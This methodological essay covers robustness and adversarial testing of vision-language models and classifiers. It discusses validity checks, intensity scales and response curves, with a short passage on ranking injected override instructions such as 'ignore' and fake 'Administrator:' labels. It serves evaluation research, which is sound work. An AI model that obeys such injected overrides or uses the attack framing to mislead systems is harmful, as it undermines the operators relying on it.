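The limit of 0.4 equals 102/255, far above the limits of 8/255 to 32/255 in the pixel attacks on VLMs, so these rates don't apply to those attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a structured pattern of only 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

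### Human checks of text attacks

Researchers studying text attacks faced this problem early because any change of wording is visible. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until a classifier errs. To check the meaning, two people judged whether 100 altered test sentences per task were similar to the originals, dissimilar or ambiguous.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. The attack TextFooler, for example, changed a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack,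 averaged 2.70.

They then used human judgements to reset the thresholds, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also added a grammar checker. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate against the classifier BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict thresholds also exclude some harmless substitutions, and a test of sentiment only requires the sentiment to survive, not the whole meaning. But the experiment does show that a success rate depends heavily on the check. TextFooler had reported higher success than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same strict checks to both search methods, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6%.

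Some later studies built human judgement into their results. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" attack success rate, which counts only successful attacks that readers would judge to have kept the original meaning. *SemAttack* (2022) had people do the classifier's task on 50 altered and 50 clean sentences per dataset. On altered Yelp reviews, they were 93.9% accurate, about two points below their accuracy on clean ones, while BERT scored zero on the altered reviews. This second design is closer to what a perturbation test needs, because it measures whether the correct answer stayed the same.

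### How a search collects invalid items

A few invalid candidates can account for a large share of the failures. Suppose a test has 1,000 candidates, and the right answer has changed in 20 of them without anyone correcting the key. If the model is marked wrong on 90% of those 20 and on 5% of the 980 valid candidates, there are 18 + 49 = 67 recorded failures. About 27% of these failures (18 of 67) are faults of the test, although only 2% of the candidates were invalid.

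In general, if a share v of the candidates is invalid, and the test marks the model wrong on a share a of those and a share b of the valid ones, the share of faulty failures is

va / (va + (1 − v)b).

False failures make up a larger share of all failures as the model improves. If the model failed on only 1% of the valid candidates, there would be about 10 real failures and still 18 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the failures would be faults of the test.

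A search that draws these candidates at random and stops at the first failure would return an invalid item 27% of the time. Most searches return invalid items more often than random drawing does, because they move towards whatever increases the model's measured error. Erasing the pedestrian reliably increases it when the answer key is "yes".

The share was almost the same on a real benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), an attack with a budget of 8/255 made a record-setting classifier fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (27.7%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the classifier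 and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The corrected figure may be too high, because the team didn't examine the 7,371 attacked images that the classifier had labelled "correctly". If the attack changed the true class of some of those too, keeping their original labels would be an invariance error.

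### What to report

Checking a random sample of candidates would miss the problem. In the example, 67 random candidates would include only one or two invalid ones, suggesting a validity rate of about 98%, but the rate among the 67 successful attacks is 73%. A study should therefore report the validity rate among successful attacks and multiply its success rate by it. In the example, valid successful attacks make up 6.7% × 0.73 = 4.9% of all candidates. If raters check only 50 successful attacks and find about 73% valid, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

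The rate also depends on whether raters agree about which items are valid. Kappa statistics correct for the agreement expected by chance, but different versions calculate it differently. Suppose two raters each accept 90% of the items and agree on 84%. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often raters choose each option, here 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and gives (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Randolph's kappa treats both options as equally likely, which makes chance agreement 0.5, and gives (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

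Weissl and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because lopsided answers lower Fleiss' kappa even when raters largely agree. But Randolph's kappa can be too high, since two careless raters who each accept nine items in ten at random would score 0.64. Readers can judge either statistic only if the study also reports the raw agreement and the share of each answer.

Comparing human accuracy on the altered items with human accuracy on the originals indicates how much harder the items have become for people in general. In the CIFAR-10 study, people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions of the 2,629 images than on the clean versions. They classified the attacked images first so that they couldn't learn the answers from the clean ones.

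### Changes that should alter the answer

A test also needs items that detect when a model ignores its input. The simplest way to build them is to pair each harmless change with one that alters the answer. For the question "Is there a pedestrian?", dimming the frame keeps the answer yes, while erasing the pedestrian changes it to no. If a model gets credit only for answering both correctly, one that always answers yes scores zero.

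*WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar logic to questions about what an action does to a scene. It changes the layout or appearance of the starting scene but keeps the action and question fixed, which exposes models that answer from the action's usual effect. GPT-5.4 answered 95.5% of the items correctly when the appearance had changed, but only 62.7% when the layout had. People scored 98.7% and 97.3%, so faulty items can't explain GPT-5.4's lower score.

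Controls also need a validity check. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) used an image editor to change objects, their attributes or their relations, then inspected the edits and discarded the roughly 10% that had failed or had altered something outside the target area. If an edit fails, a model that correctly keeps its answer appears to have ignored the image. *V-SEAM* then kept only the items on which the edit changed the model's answer. This suits its purpose of tracing how a model processes an image, but a test that did the same would discard the cases in which a model ignores the change.

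Another control removes the evidence for the answer from the picture. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its original answer after harmless changes and after crops that cut out the relevant region. The two rates differed by 0.478 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, but by only 0.025 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-Vision. Unless the crops left the evidence in place, stability on MATH-Vision is almost no evidence of whether the model used the picture. Even on TextVQA, giving more weight to answers that survived the harmless changes produced 86.2% accuracy, while asking the model about the unaltered picture the same number of times produced 87.6%.

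Editing a video can by itself hurt a model's performance, so Rahman and colleagues also changed things irrelevant to the task. They measured the share of claims in a model's written reasoning that the video supported. For CLIP-ViL, the weakest model, that share fell by 12.7 percentage points after they moved relevant objects and by 8.1 after irrelevant changes, so much of the first drop may come from the editing. For Video-LLaVA, the drops were 18.9 and 4.2 points.

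They also found that changing the video lowered the share by 18.2 points, while rewording the question lowered it by only 3.1. They took the larger drop as a sign that models rely on the video. But if a model read the altered video correctly, its claims would still be supported. The drop could equally mean that the model kept describing the original scene.

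## How the intensity of a perturbation is set and measured

A change that passes a validity check at one strength can fail it at another. For example, the pedestrian in the crossing clip is visible through light fog but not through thick fog. The test author therefore has to decide how strongly to apply each change, and needs a unit for that strength.

### Units and levels

Each kind of change has its own unit, and each unit leaves out something that matters to the model.

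| Change | Usual unit | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | brightness steps out of 255 | whether a search chose the pattern |
| Blur | width in pixels | the size of the object to recognise |
| Rotation | degrees | how far the object is from the centre of the picture |
| Late frames | seconds | how fast the scene is changing |
| Rewording | share of words or characters changed | which words changed |

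Benchmarks often replace these units with numbered levels, typically 1 to 5, but the numbers don't make the units comparable. In *CrowdCC*, a test of models that count people in crowds, Hasan and Peng (2026) warn that their levels are ordered within each corruption but don't imply equal strength or difficulty across corruptions.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much the levels change an image in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They took 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark with five levels, and from its extensions, applied them to ordinary photographs, and compared the results with the originals. The table gives some of their figures for level 3. Pixel distance is again the root-mean-square change, converted here from the decibel values they report.

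| Corruption at level 3 | Pixel distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Colour saturation | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Fog | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Which perturbation is strongest at level 3 depends on the measure. Fog changes the pixels about five times as much as JPEG compression, yet the two have nearly the same LPIPS score. Blur and saturation change the pixels by the same amount, but their LPIPS scores differ by a factor of five.

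A higher level does not always change the picture more, either. By both measures, saturation changes the picture less at level 3 than at level 2. Becker and colleagues also compared two programs that each offer a "Gaussian blur" with five levels, and found that the same level gave different amounts of blur in the two programs.

### Choosing parameter values

The simplest way to set an intensity scale is to pick a few values of a parameter in the program that makes the change. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests detectors that search drone images for missing people, simulates low light by keeping 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the light. These are losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 photographic stops, where each stop halves the light.

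The choice of unit affects the shape of the response curve. In stops, the three levels are about evenly spaced. As shares of light removed, they are 67%, 87% and 95.5%, which are closer together at the dark end. If accuracy fell by the same amount with every stop, a plot against the share of light removed would show it falling slowly and then steeply. Both plots would be correct, but a reader who saw only the second might conclude that the model has a breaking point.

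Sizes in pixels cause a different problem. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale their motion blur with the picture, so at its strongest it is 100 pixels long in a frame 4,000 pixels wide and 16 pixels long in a frame 640 pixels wide. But most people in both sets of images have bounding boxes of 32² to 96² pixels, so the same level smears a person across more than their own width in the wider frames and only part of it in the narrower ones. In an 896-pixel frame of the crossing clip, the blur would be 22 pixels long, nearly twice the width of the pedestrian. Hasan and Peng avoid this by scaling their motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each picture.

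A list of parameter values also gives no basis for choosing the highest intensity. *SwordBench* (2026) omits level 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest, because corruption at that level often hides the object that the model has to recognise.

### Stopping at the human limit

For *PerturbationDrive*, a tool for testing driving systems (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), three assessors independently raised the strength of each kind of change until they could no longer confidently tell from the image what a driver should do. They agreed on a threshold, set the maximum strength just below it, and divided the range beneath into five equal steps.

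This gives the top level a similar meaning across perturbations. Level 5 of fog and level 5 of blur are both about as much as a person can cope with. The lower levels are less comparable, because their spacing depends on the unit used to make the steps equal. Suppose people can cope with dimming until only 4.5% of the light remains. Five equal steps in the amount of light would put level 3 at 43% of the original light, while equal steps in stops would put it at 16%.

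The limit also depends on the question. In uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera shrinks by the same factor with every metre. If a quarter of the contrast survives for a pedestrian 25 metres away, only a sixteenth survives for a traffic light at 50 metres. An assessor could still see that the car has to brake and would accept the fog, but might no longer be able to tell whether the light turned red before the pedestrian set off. A VLM test with several questions per clip would need either a separate limit for each question or the lowest of those limits for all of them.

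For moving effects such as falling snow, Leonhard and colleagues instead varied an overlay's opacity from 20% to 100%. Level 5 then means an overlay at full opacity, whether or not a person could still drive with that view, so the top level has two meanings within the same tool.

### Counting how much of the text changed

For text, one can count the affected words or characters. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, a method for training robot policies to withstand disturbances, define a disturbance percentage:

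D = (number of corrupted or inserted elements) / (length of the original instruction).

The tests insert gibberish at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times the length of the instruction, or replace 5%, 15% or 30% of its characters with lookalikes such as "å" for "a". On a 90-character instruction, the strongest gibberish setting adds 90 characters but leaves the instruction intact, while the strongest substitution setting alters 27 characters that the model needs to read. The gibberish has more than three times the measured intensity (1 versus 0.3), but it isn't necessarily three times as hard for the model to handle.

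D can exceed 1 when descriptions are added, although its definition limits it to values between 0 and 1. In one printed example, 42 words about irrelevant objects precede an 18-word instruction, so D is 2.3.

Xie and colleagues measure the intensity of an image perturbation by the size of the pixel change relative to the image, the share of the image covered, or the rotation or shift as a share of the maximum allowed. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the image is hidden or that it has been rotated by half the maximum angle. Doubling that maximum would halve the score of the same rotation. The scores are mainly used to introduce mild perturbations before strong ones during training, so they only need to rank perturbations of each kind in roughly the right order.

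### Measuring the change in the input

Intensity can also be measured on the finished image rather than read from the parameter. Vinaykumar and Kamasani assign each corruption a statistic, such as average brightness for low light, contrast for smoke, or the share of the image covered for floodwater. A program checks that the statistic's average over a fixed set of 20 images moves in the right direction from one level to the next. They found no usable statistic for rain, because added streaks increase edge strength while the blur that accompanies heavier rain reduces it. They used the number of streaks instead.

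A statistic such as contrast can show that level 3 of smoke is stronger than level 2, but not that smoke and dust are equally hard for a detector. At level 3, images with smoke and images with dust have almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39.1% of the people through smoke and 5.8% through dust. The simulated dust also has a different colour and includes coarse grains near the lens. Contrast does not measure either of these differences.

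To keep their simulated rain within realistic bounds, Hasan and Peng chose its contrast and colour saturation from the range they found in photographs of real rain. This rules out some implausible strengths, although two pictures can have the same contrast and saturation and still look different.

### Matching the harm to a reference model

Intensity can also be set by a perturbation's effect on a model, which is what testers care about, but the scale then depends on the model used. Suppose a test author defines level 3 of every corruption as the strength at which a reference model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. Level 3 of fog and level 3 of blur then lower that model's accuracy equally, but not necessarily that of other models. If the reference model is unusually bad at reading blurred pictures, level 3 of blur will be faint, and most other models will appear robust to it.

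The scale is also circular, because it defines a stronger perturbation as one that lowers the reference model's accuracy more. It therefore can't provide evidence that stronger perturbations reduce that model's accuracy. It also can't show whether fog or blur is worse for the model, because the two are equal by definition at any given intensity. The scale carries over to other models only to the extent that they fail in the same way.

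Leonhard and colleagues made a ranking of this kind. They ran DAVE-2, a neural network that controls a car from camera images, through 2,450 simulated scenarios (49 kinds of change, at five levels, on ten roads) and ordered the kinds of change by how much they degraded its driving. The circularity matters little there because the ranking is used only to guide a search algorithm's choice of tests. The search may be less efficient for a driving system with different weaknesses, but it still runs each candidate test on that system. The same ranking would be poor evidence that one kind of change is stronger than another in general.

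Using a reference model can also distort scores, though this problem is milder because it doesn't affect the intensity levels themselves. Following ImageNet-C, Hasan and Peng divide each model's error under a corruption by the error of a reference model, CSRNet, and average the ratios. If CSRNet does unusually badly under one corruption, the division makes every other model look good on it.

### Requested and achieved intensity

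The actual strength of a perturbation may differ from the strength requested. The video editors, for example, made only a fraction of the requested change. Similarly, a language model asked for a drastic paraphrase may return something close to the original.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, therefore regrades the texts after generating them. The framework starts from 100 school mathematics problems and asks a language model for altered versions at five levels. Automatic checks reject versions that don't do what their category requires, which for most categories means keeping the numbers and the meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. For most kinds of change, a program then computes

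score = 1 − 2M / T,

where M is the number of characters that match in sequence and T is the combined length of the two texts. The score determines the level, using separate bands for each kind of change. A text that the author requested at level 3 but that measures as level 2 counts as level 2, so the response curve shows the strength achieved.

The separate bands are necessary because additions and replacements affect the score differently. Adding n characters of padding to an intact problem of n characters gives a score of 1 − 2n/3n = 0.33. A paraphrase of the same length as the original gets this score when a third of the original has been replaced. Swapping two equally long sentences gives about 0.5, even though every word is still there. The score is reproducible, but it measures how much of the character sequence changed rather than how much harder the text became.

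Regrading can also change which problems appear at each level. Some problems may be hard to paraphrase drastically without changing their meaning, so they would be scarce at level 5. A difference in accuracy between levels 1 and 5 could then be partly due to the levels containing different problems. A fairer comparison would use only problems that have valid versions at every level.

### Changes without a natural scale

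Some changes, such as reversing a clip, are all or nothing. A test author could instead shuffle the frames to different degrees, but there is more than one way to measure the degree. For example, a model reads 20 frames from the crossing clip. Swapping neighbouring frames in pairs moves all 20 by one place, while swapping the first frame with the last moves only those two, by 19 places each. The first shuffle is stronger when measured by the number of frames moved, but the second is stronger when measured by the total distance they move.

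An injected sentence has no obvious scale either, because its effect depends on what it tells the model to do. For this reason, Xie and colleagues leave injected commands and fake role labels out of their difficulty measure. Golsefid does rank conflicting instructions, from mild suggestions ("perhaps") through explicit overrides ("ignore") to claims of authority ("Administrator:"). The ranking reflects how forceful a person might find each instruction, but a model could resist an explicit override and still follow a mild suggestion.

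Numbering unordered categories can produce a misleading curve. Golsefid includes five kinds of unanswerable question, labelled L1 to L5, which it says differ in kind, not strength. The fifth contains questions with an impossible premise, which three of the four models recognised only 7% to 8% of the time. Averaged over all kinds of change, the models' accuracy holds up fairly well through level 4 and then drops sharply at level 5, largely because of these questions. If they had been labelled L1, the drop would have come at level 1.

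Other changes can be measured on more than one scale. Noise that varies from frame to frame has at least two measurable properties, its strength and how quickly it changes. Xie and colleagues find no clear order for such noise, so they test it at a "fixed intermediate difficulty", but a study could vary each property while holding the other constant.

### When a quality measure doesn't follow the levels

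*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) checks its corruption levels against a separate measure. The dataset has ten short driving clips, each with 12 kinds of corruption at five levels. Every clip also has a health index between 0 and 1, where higher means a healthier camera image.

This index has two versions. A program calculates the "ground-truth" version from the intended severity and a weight for each corruption, without using the picture. This version falls steadily as the level rises for all 12 corruptions, which Aher takes as confirmation that the index is in the right order. But it would fall just as steadily if the corruption software had failed and left every clip unchanged.

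A neural network estimates the other version from the frames. Its estimates have a correlation of only 0.34 with the first version, and they fall consistently from level to level for just six of the 12 corruptions. The table shows the average estimates for four of them. The average for clean clips is 0.380.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.353 | 0.208 | 0.059 |
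| Fog | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| JPEG compression | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.333 |
| Sensor noise | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.457 |

The network scores clips with moderate sensor noise as healthier than clean ones, and clips with the mildest fog as being as bad as those with the worst underexposure, although level 1 is meant to be barely perceptible. At least some of this is probably network error, since two clean night clips also scored only 0.149 and 0.181. But the levels could also be set wrongly; the mildest fog, for instance, may be thicker than intended. Measuring the pixel change directly, or asking people to rank the clips by quality, would show whether they are. The ground-truth index can't show this because it contains no information about the finished clips.

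### What a study must report

Readers learn very little from a perturbation's name unless its intensity is also given as a number. Under "Gaussian noise", the original OpenVLA completed 65.5% of tasks in the main evaluation by Xie and colleagues, but 0.8% in their comparison with other training methods. The most likely reason is that the noise was much stronger in the comparison, where its standard deviation was 0.2745, or 70 of 255 brightness steps. Another researcher can recreate the noise from that figure, but not from the words "intermediate difficulty" alone.

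A study should give the parameter values behind each intensity level, with their units, and identify the software and its version. It should also explain how the maximum was chosen. If people set the maximum, the study should report how many there were and what question they were asked. For an attack, it should report the number and size of the steps as well as the budget.

The study must also state the resolution at which it applied the change and any later processing of the image. Blurring a frame by 22 pixels and then shrinking it to half its width gives the model a blur of 11 pixels. Shrinking by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels also halves the standard deviation of independent random noise. For the same reason, reproducing the results of Vinaykumar and Kamasani on one of their two datasets requires the same resized copy of the images.

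Researchers also need to record random choices, because two rain patterns with the same number of streaks can cover different objects. Vinaykumar and Kamasani derive the random seed from the image's identifier, the corruption, the level and one overall seed, so the software produces identical files every time. Aher stores the generation parameters with each clip.

A study should report the achieved strength of the finished items and how much it varies within each level. Vinaykumar and Kamasani check only the average over 20 images, and they note that the order of the levels can be reversed for a single image. If many items overlap like this, a flat response curve may mean only that neighbouring levels barely differed.

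## What a test at one intensity can and cannot show

Let A(s) be a model's accuracy at intensity s, and A(0) its accuracy on the unaltered items. A study that tests a single level s₀ measures two points on the response curve, A(0) and A(s₀), and nothing between or beyond them. The drop A(0) − A(s₀) would be the same whether accuracy fell steadily between those points, held until just short of s₀ and then collapsed, or reached its lowest value early and stayed there.

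### Two models that look alike

Suppose two models are equally accurate on clear images, and a test has three levels of fog. The last two rows of the table show what someone would predict after testing only at level 2 and assuming the loss grows in proportion to the fog level.

| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Model B | 8 | 12 | 15 |
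| Model A, straight line through level 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Model B, straight line through level 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

A is better by 6 points in light fog, and B is better by 25 in thick fog. At level 2, though, they differ by only two points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with a few hundred test items. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that it hardly matters which model goes into the car. The straight line is even more misleading, because it predicts that A will still be slightly ahead at level 3. Its predictions also change with the unit chosen for intensity.

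Testing at a single level therefore can't support many of the conclusions readers want from a robustness test. It can't show that a model degrades gracefully, which depends on the shape of the curve, or that it copes with fog up to level 2, which depends on where the threshold is. Calling A the more robust model also ranks the two models at levels nobody tested.

### Why more levels are not a proof either

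Testing at more intensities narrows the gaps between tested levels, but the ranking of two models can still reverse within those gaps. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove this for attacks on classifiers in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For any two finite lists of perturbation budgets with no budget in common, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Neither classifier makes any errors on unaltered items.

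In the construction, all items lie on a number line, with one class to the left of −d and the other to the right of d. The first classifier's boundary is at −d and the second's is at d. An attack that can move items only a short distance can fool the first classifier only on left-hand items and the second only on right-hand items. The first classifier's response curve therefore depends on the positions of the left-hand items and the second's on the positions of the right-hand items, so the curves can be made to cross any number of times.

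Real models are unlikely to behave this way, although Risse and colleagues did find crossings among real image classifiers. But the proof shows that any claim about untested levels needs an assumption about the curve. A useful one is that accuracy never rises as intensity increases. At any intensity between levels 2 and 3, model A's loss would then be between 10 and 40 points, and model B's between 12 and 15. Because the range for A is so wide, a follow-up study should next test a level between 2 and 3.

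Developers can also tune a model to a single published intensity. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for classifiers trained to withstand changes up to a chosen budget. On two of four datasets, the slope changed at about that budget, which a test at that budget alone would not show. They read the change as a possible sign of overfitting, since training may push a classifier's boundaries only just past the required distance.

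### Comparing fog with blur

Many studies apply several kinds of perturbation at one level each and then rank the kinds. If fog lowers a model's score by 20 points and blur lowers it by 5, the difference may come from the kind of perturbation, its strength or both. Doubling the width of the blur might lower the score by 30 points and reverse the ranking. Testing more images wouldn't separate these effects, because all images with the same kind of perturbation have it at the same strength.

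Labels such as "mild" and "strong" do not make levels comparable across types of perturbation. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a strong reduction in brightness lowered nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The pairs of early and late changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* had the same problem, because they could differ in strength as well as timing.

Whole curves don't completely solve this, because fog density and blur width have no common scale. One option is to claim only that the fog tested did more harm than the blur tested. Another is to match each kind of perturbation to the strength it has in practice. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a study of how VLMs measure change in cities, fitted the strength of its simulated fog and rain to street photographs of real fog and rain. If the fit is good, a comparison of the two applies to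 typical fog and typical rain.

A third approach makes the harm equal and compares something else. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind. For each model, benchmark and degradation, the researchers tried four severities on 200 questions and chose the lowest that cost at least 15 points. They then measured the drop Δ on the full set and called a condition matched if

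Δ + 1.645 × SE(Δ) ≥ 15 points,

where SE is the standard error. Of 57 conditions, 47 passed.

This rule is lenient. A drop of 12 points with a standard error of 2 passes, since 12 + 3.3 = 15.3, and noisier measurements pass more easily. The researchers also kept the one condition with a drop above 30 points. "Matched" therefore means only that the data don't clearly show a shortfall, and the damage may still differ between conditions. The procedure still removes the largest differences in strength, which is what a study of repair needs. Like any scale matched on harm, it can't show which degradation is the most harmful.

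### Floors and ceilings

A model with low accuracy on clear images can't lose much in fog. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25% on average. If the fog is so thick that models can only guess, a model that scores 30% on clear images loses about 5 points and one that scores 80% loses about 55, so the weaker model appears far more robust.

One safeguard is to leave out questions that the model can't answer even on clean images. The repair study dropped any family of questions on which the model's clean accuracy was not significantly above chance, which removed the distance questions for LLaVA on one benchmark.

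*VLM-RobustBench* instead divides the loss in accuracy by the accuracy the model gains from having the image. Suppose two models both score 50% without an image, but with a clear one the first scores 80% and the second 60%. If fog lowers each score by 10 points, the first model loses a third of its gain and the second loses all of it. A loss above 100% means that the model scores lower with the altered image than with no image. The ratio becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero.

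The same disturbance causes a smaller drop when a model's accuracy starts near 100%. Suppose fog affects every model equally, dividing its odds of a right answer by 2.7. A model at 98% has odds of 49 to 1, which fall to 18 to 1, or about 95%, a loss of 3 points. A model at 73% has odds of 2.7 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, or 50%, a loss of 23 points.

A study can also choose an intensity that keeps accuracy away from both extremes. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compares attacks at a budget chosen separately for each model and attack scenario, so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. A better attack can then produce measurably lower accuracy than a weaker one. This works for comparing attacks but not models, because the budget differs between models.

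### Why a larger budget can't be safer

The worst case follows a rule that average harm does not. Let m(x, ε) be 1 if some change within the budget ε makes the model fail on item x, and 0 otherwise. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so m can switch from 0 to 1 as ε grows but never back. The worst-case failure rate W(ε) is the average of m over all items, and therefore

W(ε₁) ≤ W(ε₂) whenever ε₁ ≤ ε₂.

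If an attack hides the pedestrian at 4/255 but fails to hide her at 8/255, the search is at fault, because the noise that worked at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore treat a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign of a flawed attack. They note that the number of steps an attack needs generally grows in proportion to the distortion allowed, so a number that is enough at a small budget may be too low at a large one. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack improves.

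A plateau is less conclusive. The true curve is flat between two budgets when no item's smallest harmful change falls between them, but the search can also produce a plateau in the measured curve. The object stage of the Spatial Temporal Coherence Attack could not move a pixel by more than 20/255, so running it from the same starting point at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255 would produce identical images and a flat curve.

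The large-budget end of the curve provides another check on the attack. At a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so a classifier can do no better than guess. A VLM may still answer some questions from their wording, but its accuracy under attack should be no higher than its accuracy on grey pictures. If it is higher, the search has missed changes that would have worked.

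The rule also means that a test at one level can support conclusions about others. If an attack makes a model fail on 30% of items at 8/255, the worst-case failure rate at every larger budget is at least 30%. For smaller budgets, a proof that no change within 8/255 causes failure would also hold at 4/255, but a failed attack gives no such guarantee because the search may have missed a harmful change.

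An attack's measured success rate can fall as the perturbation budget grows, for two reasons. Models that pick their words at random can fail on an item once and pass it the next time, so small dips may be due to chance. Checking validity after the search can also lower the rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 items at 4/255, all with valid changes, and on 60 at 16/255, of which raters reject 35 because the noise hides the object. The count of valid successes drops from 30 to 25, although at least 30 items have a valid harmful change within 16/255, since any change within 4/255 is also within 16/255. This drop disappears if an item counts as failed at every budget from the smallest one at which the attack found a valid change.

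The rule applies to the worst-case perturbation for the target, so it may not hold for an attack built on a surrogate. The noise that is worst for the surrogate may transfer less well to the target as the budget grows. If attack success falls as a result, the drop reflects the weaker transfer more than the target's robustness.

### Average harm follows no such rule

A fog test at level 3 doesn't include the level 2 versions of the images. An ordinary corruption test applies exactly level 3 to every image, so some items may be easier than they were at level 2. If the tester could instead pick any density up to level 3 for each image, the worst-case result again could not improve as the limit rose.

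If a model is right on a share p of the clean items, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)u − pv,

where u is the share of wrong answers that turn right and v the share of right answers that turn wrong. Suppose strong fog reduces a model to guessing among four options, so that u = 0.25 and v = 0.75. A model that started at 60% loses 35 points. One that started at 20%, because some systematic error kept it below chance, gains 5.

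*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been right, but also pushed some wrong answers further towards the right one. The paper interprets these gains as instability rather than repair, which fits the guessing example. Other gains may be genuine. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), GPT-4o and GLM4.5v counted objects more accurately after random colour changes, possibly because the colours made the objects easier to tell apart.

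A rise in average accuracy is a good reason to inspect the altered images, but it does not prove that the software has an error.

### When one level is enough

One valid failure is enough to show that a perturbation can cause an error. If the model overlooks the pedestrian in one foggy clip where people can see her, we know fog can cause this error, even without a response curve. The same is true of an attack that makes a robot drop a knife.

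A test at one intensity can also compare systems at that intensity. If two models answer the same questions about the same foggy clips, the comparison is fair for that fog density. A buyer who requires a loss of no more than 5 points at a specified visibility can accept or reject each model based on a test at that visibility. The result is misleading only when someone drops the condition and calls one model "more robust to fog".

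The case for testing at one intensity is strongest when the intensity in deployment is known and fixed. If a fleet's dashcams all compress video at the same quality, the most relevant number is accuracy at that quality. Results at other qualities would apply to cameras the operator doesn't own. The argument fails for fog, which varies in density, and it weakens if the operator later buys different cameras.

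With a fixed number of model answers, testing more levels means testing fewer items. A study limited to 1,600 answers can test 800 items in the clean condition and at one level, or 400 items in the clean condition and at three levels. The single-level design measures its one drop more precisely, by a factor of √2. Every added level also needs its own validity check. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, testing three settings of each change would have tripled the nearly 20,000 robot runs that the review took. It was reasonable to cover 42 kinds of change at one setting each instead, as long as readers don't take the results as a ranking of the kinds or as evidence about stronger or weaker versions of them.

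### Where the advice to report whole curves comes from

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues already recommended plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the axis until the attack always succeeds. This was mainly to catch broken attacks, since a curve that dips or levels off too early reveals a faulty search. In the same year, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve as an object of study in its own right, to separate the analysis of robustness from the arbitrary choice of one threshold. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added a second curve that plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, such as the number of steps.

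Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues against leaderboards that still rank classifiers at a single budget.

Measuring accuracy across a range of budgets need not take much more computation than measuring it at one. For each item, one can look for the size d(x) of the smallest change that makes the model fail, rather than only test whether an attack succeeds within 8/255. The accuracy at any budget ε is the share of items with d(x) > ε. An attack designed for a fixed budget can also be used to find d(x) by binary search. Because success at one budget implies that success is possible at every larger one, five attempts are enough to find the smallest successful budget among 31.

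Suppose the smallest harmful brightness changes for five items are 2, 3, 3, 7 and 12 steps for one model and 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 steps for another.

| Budget, out of 255 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's accuracy | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Second model's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0% |

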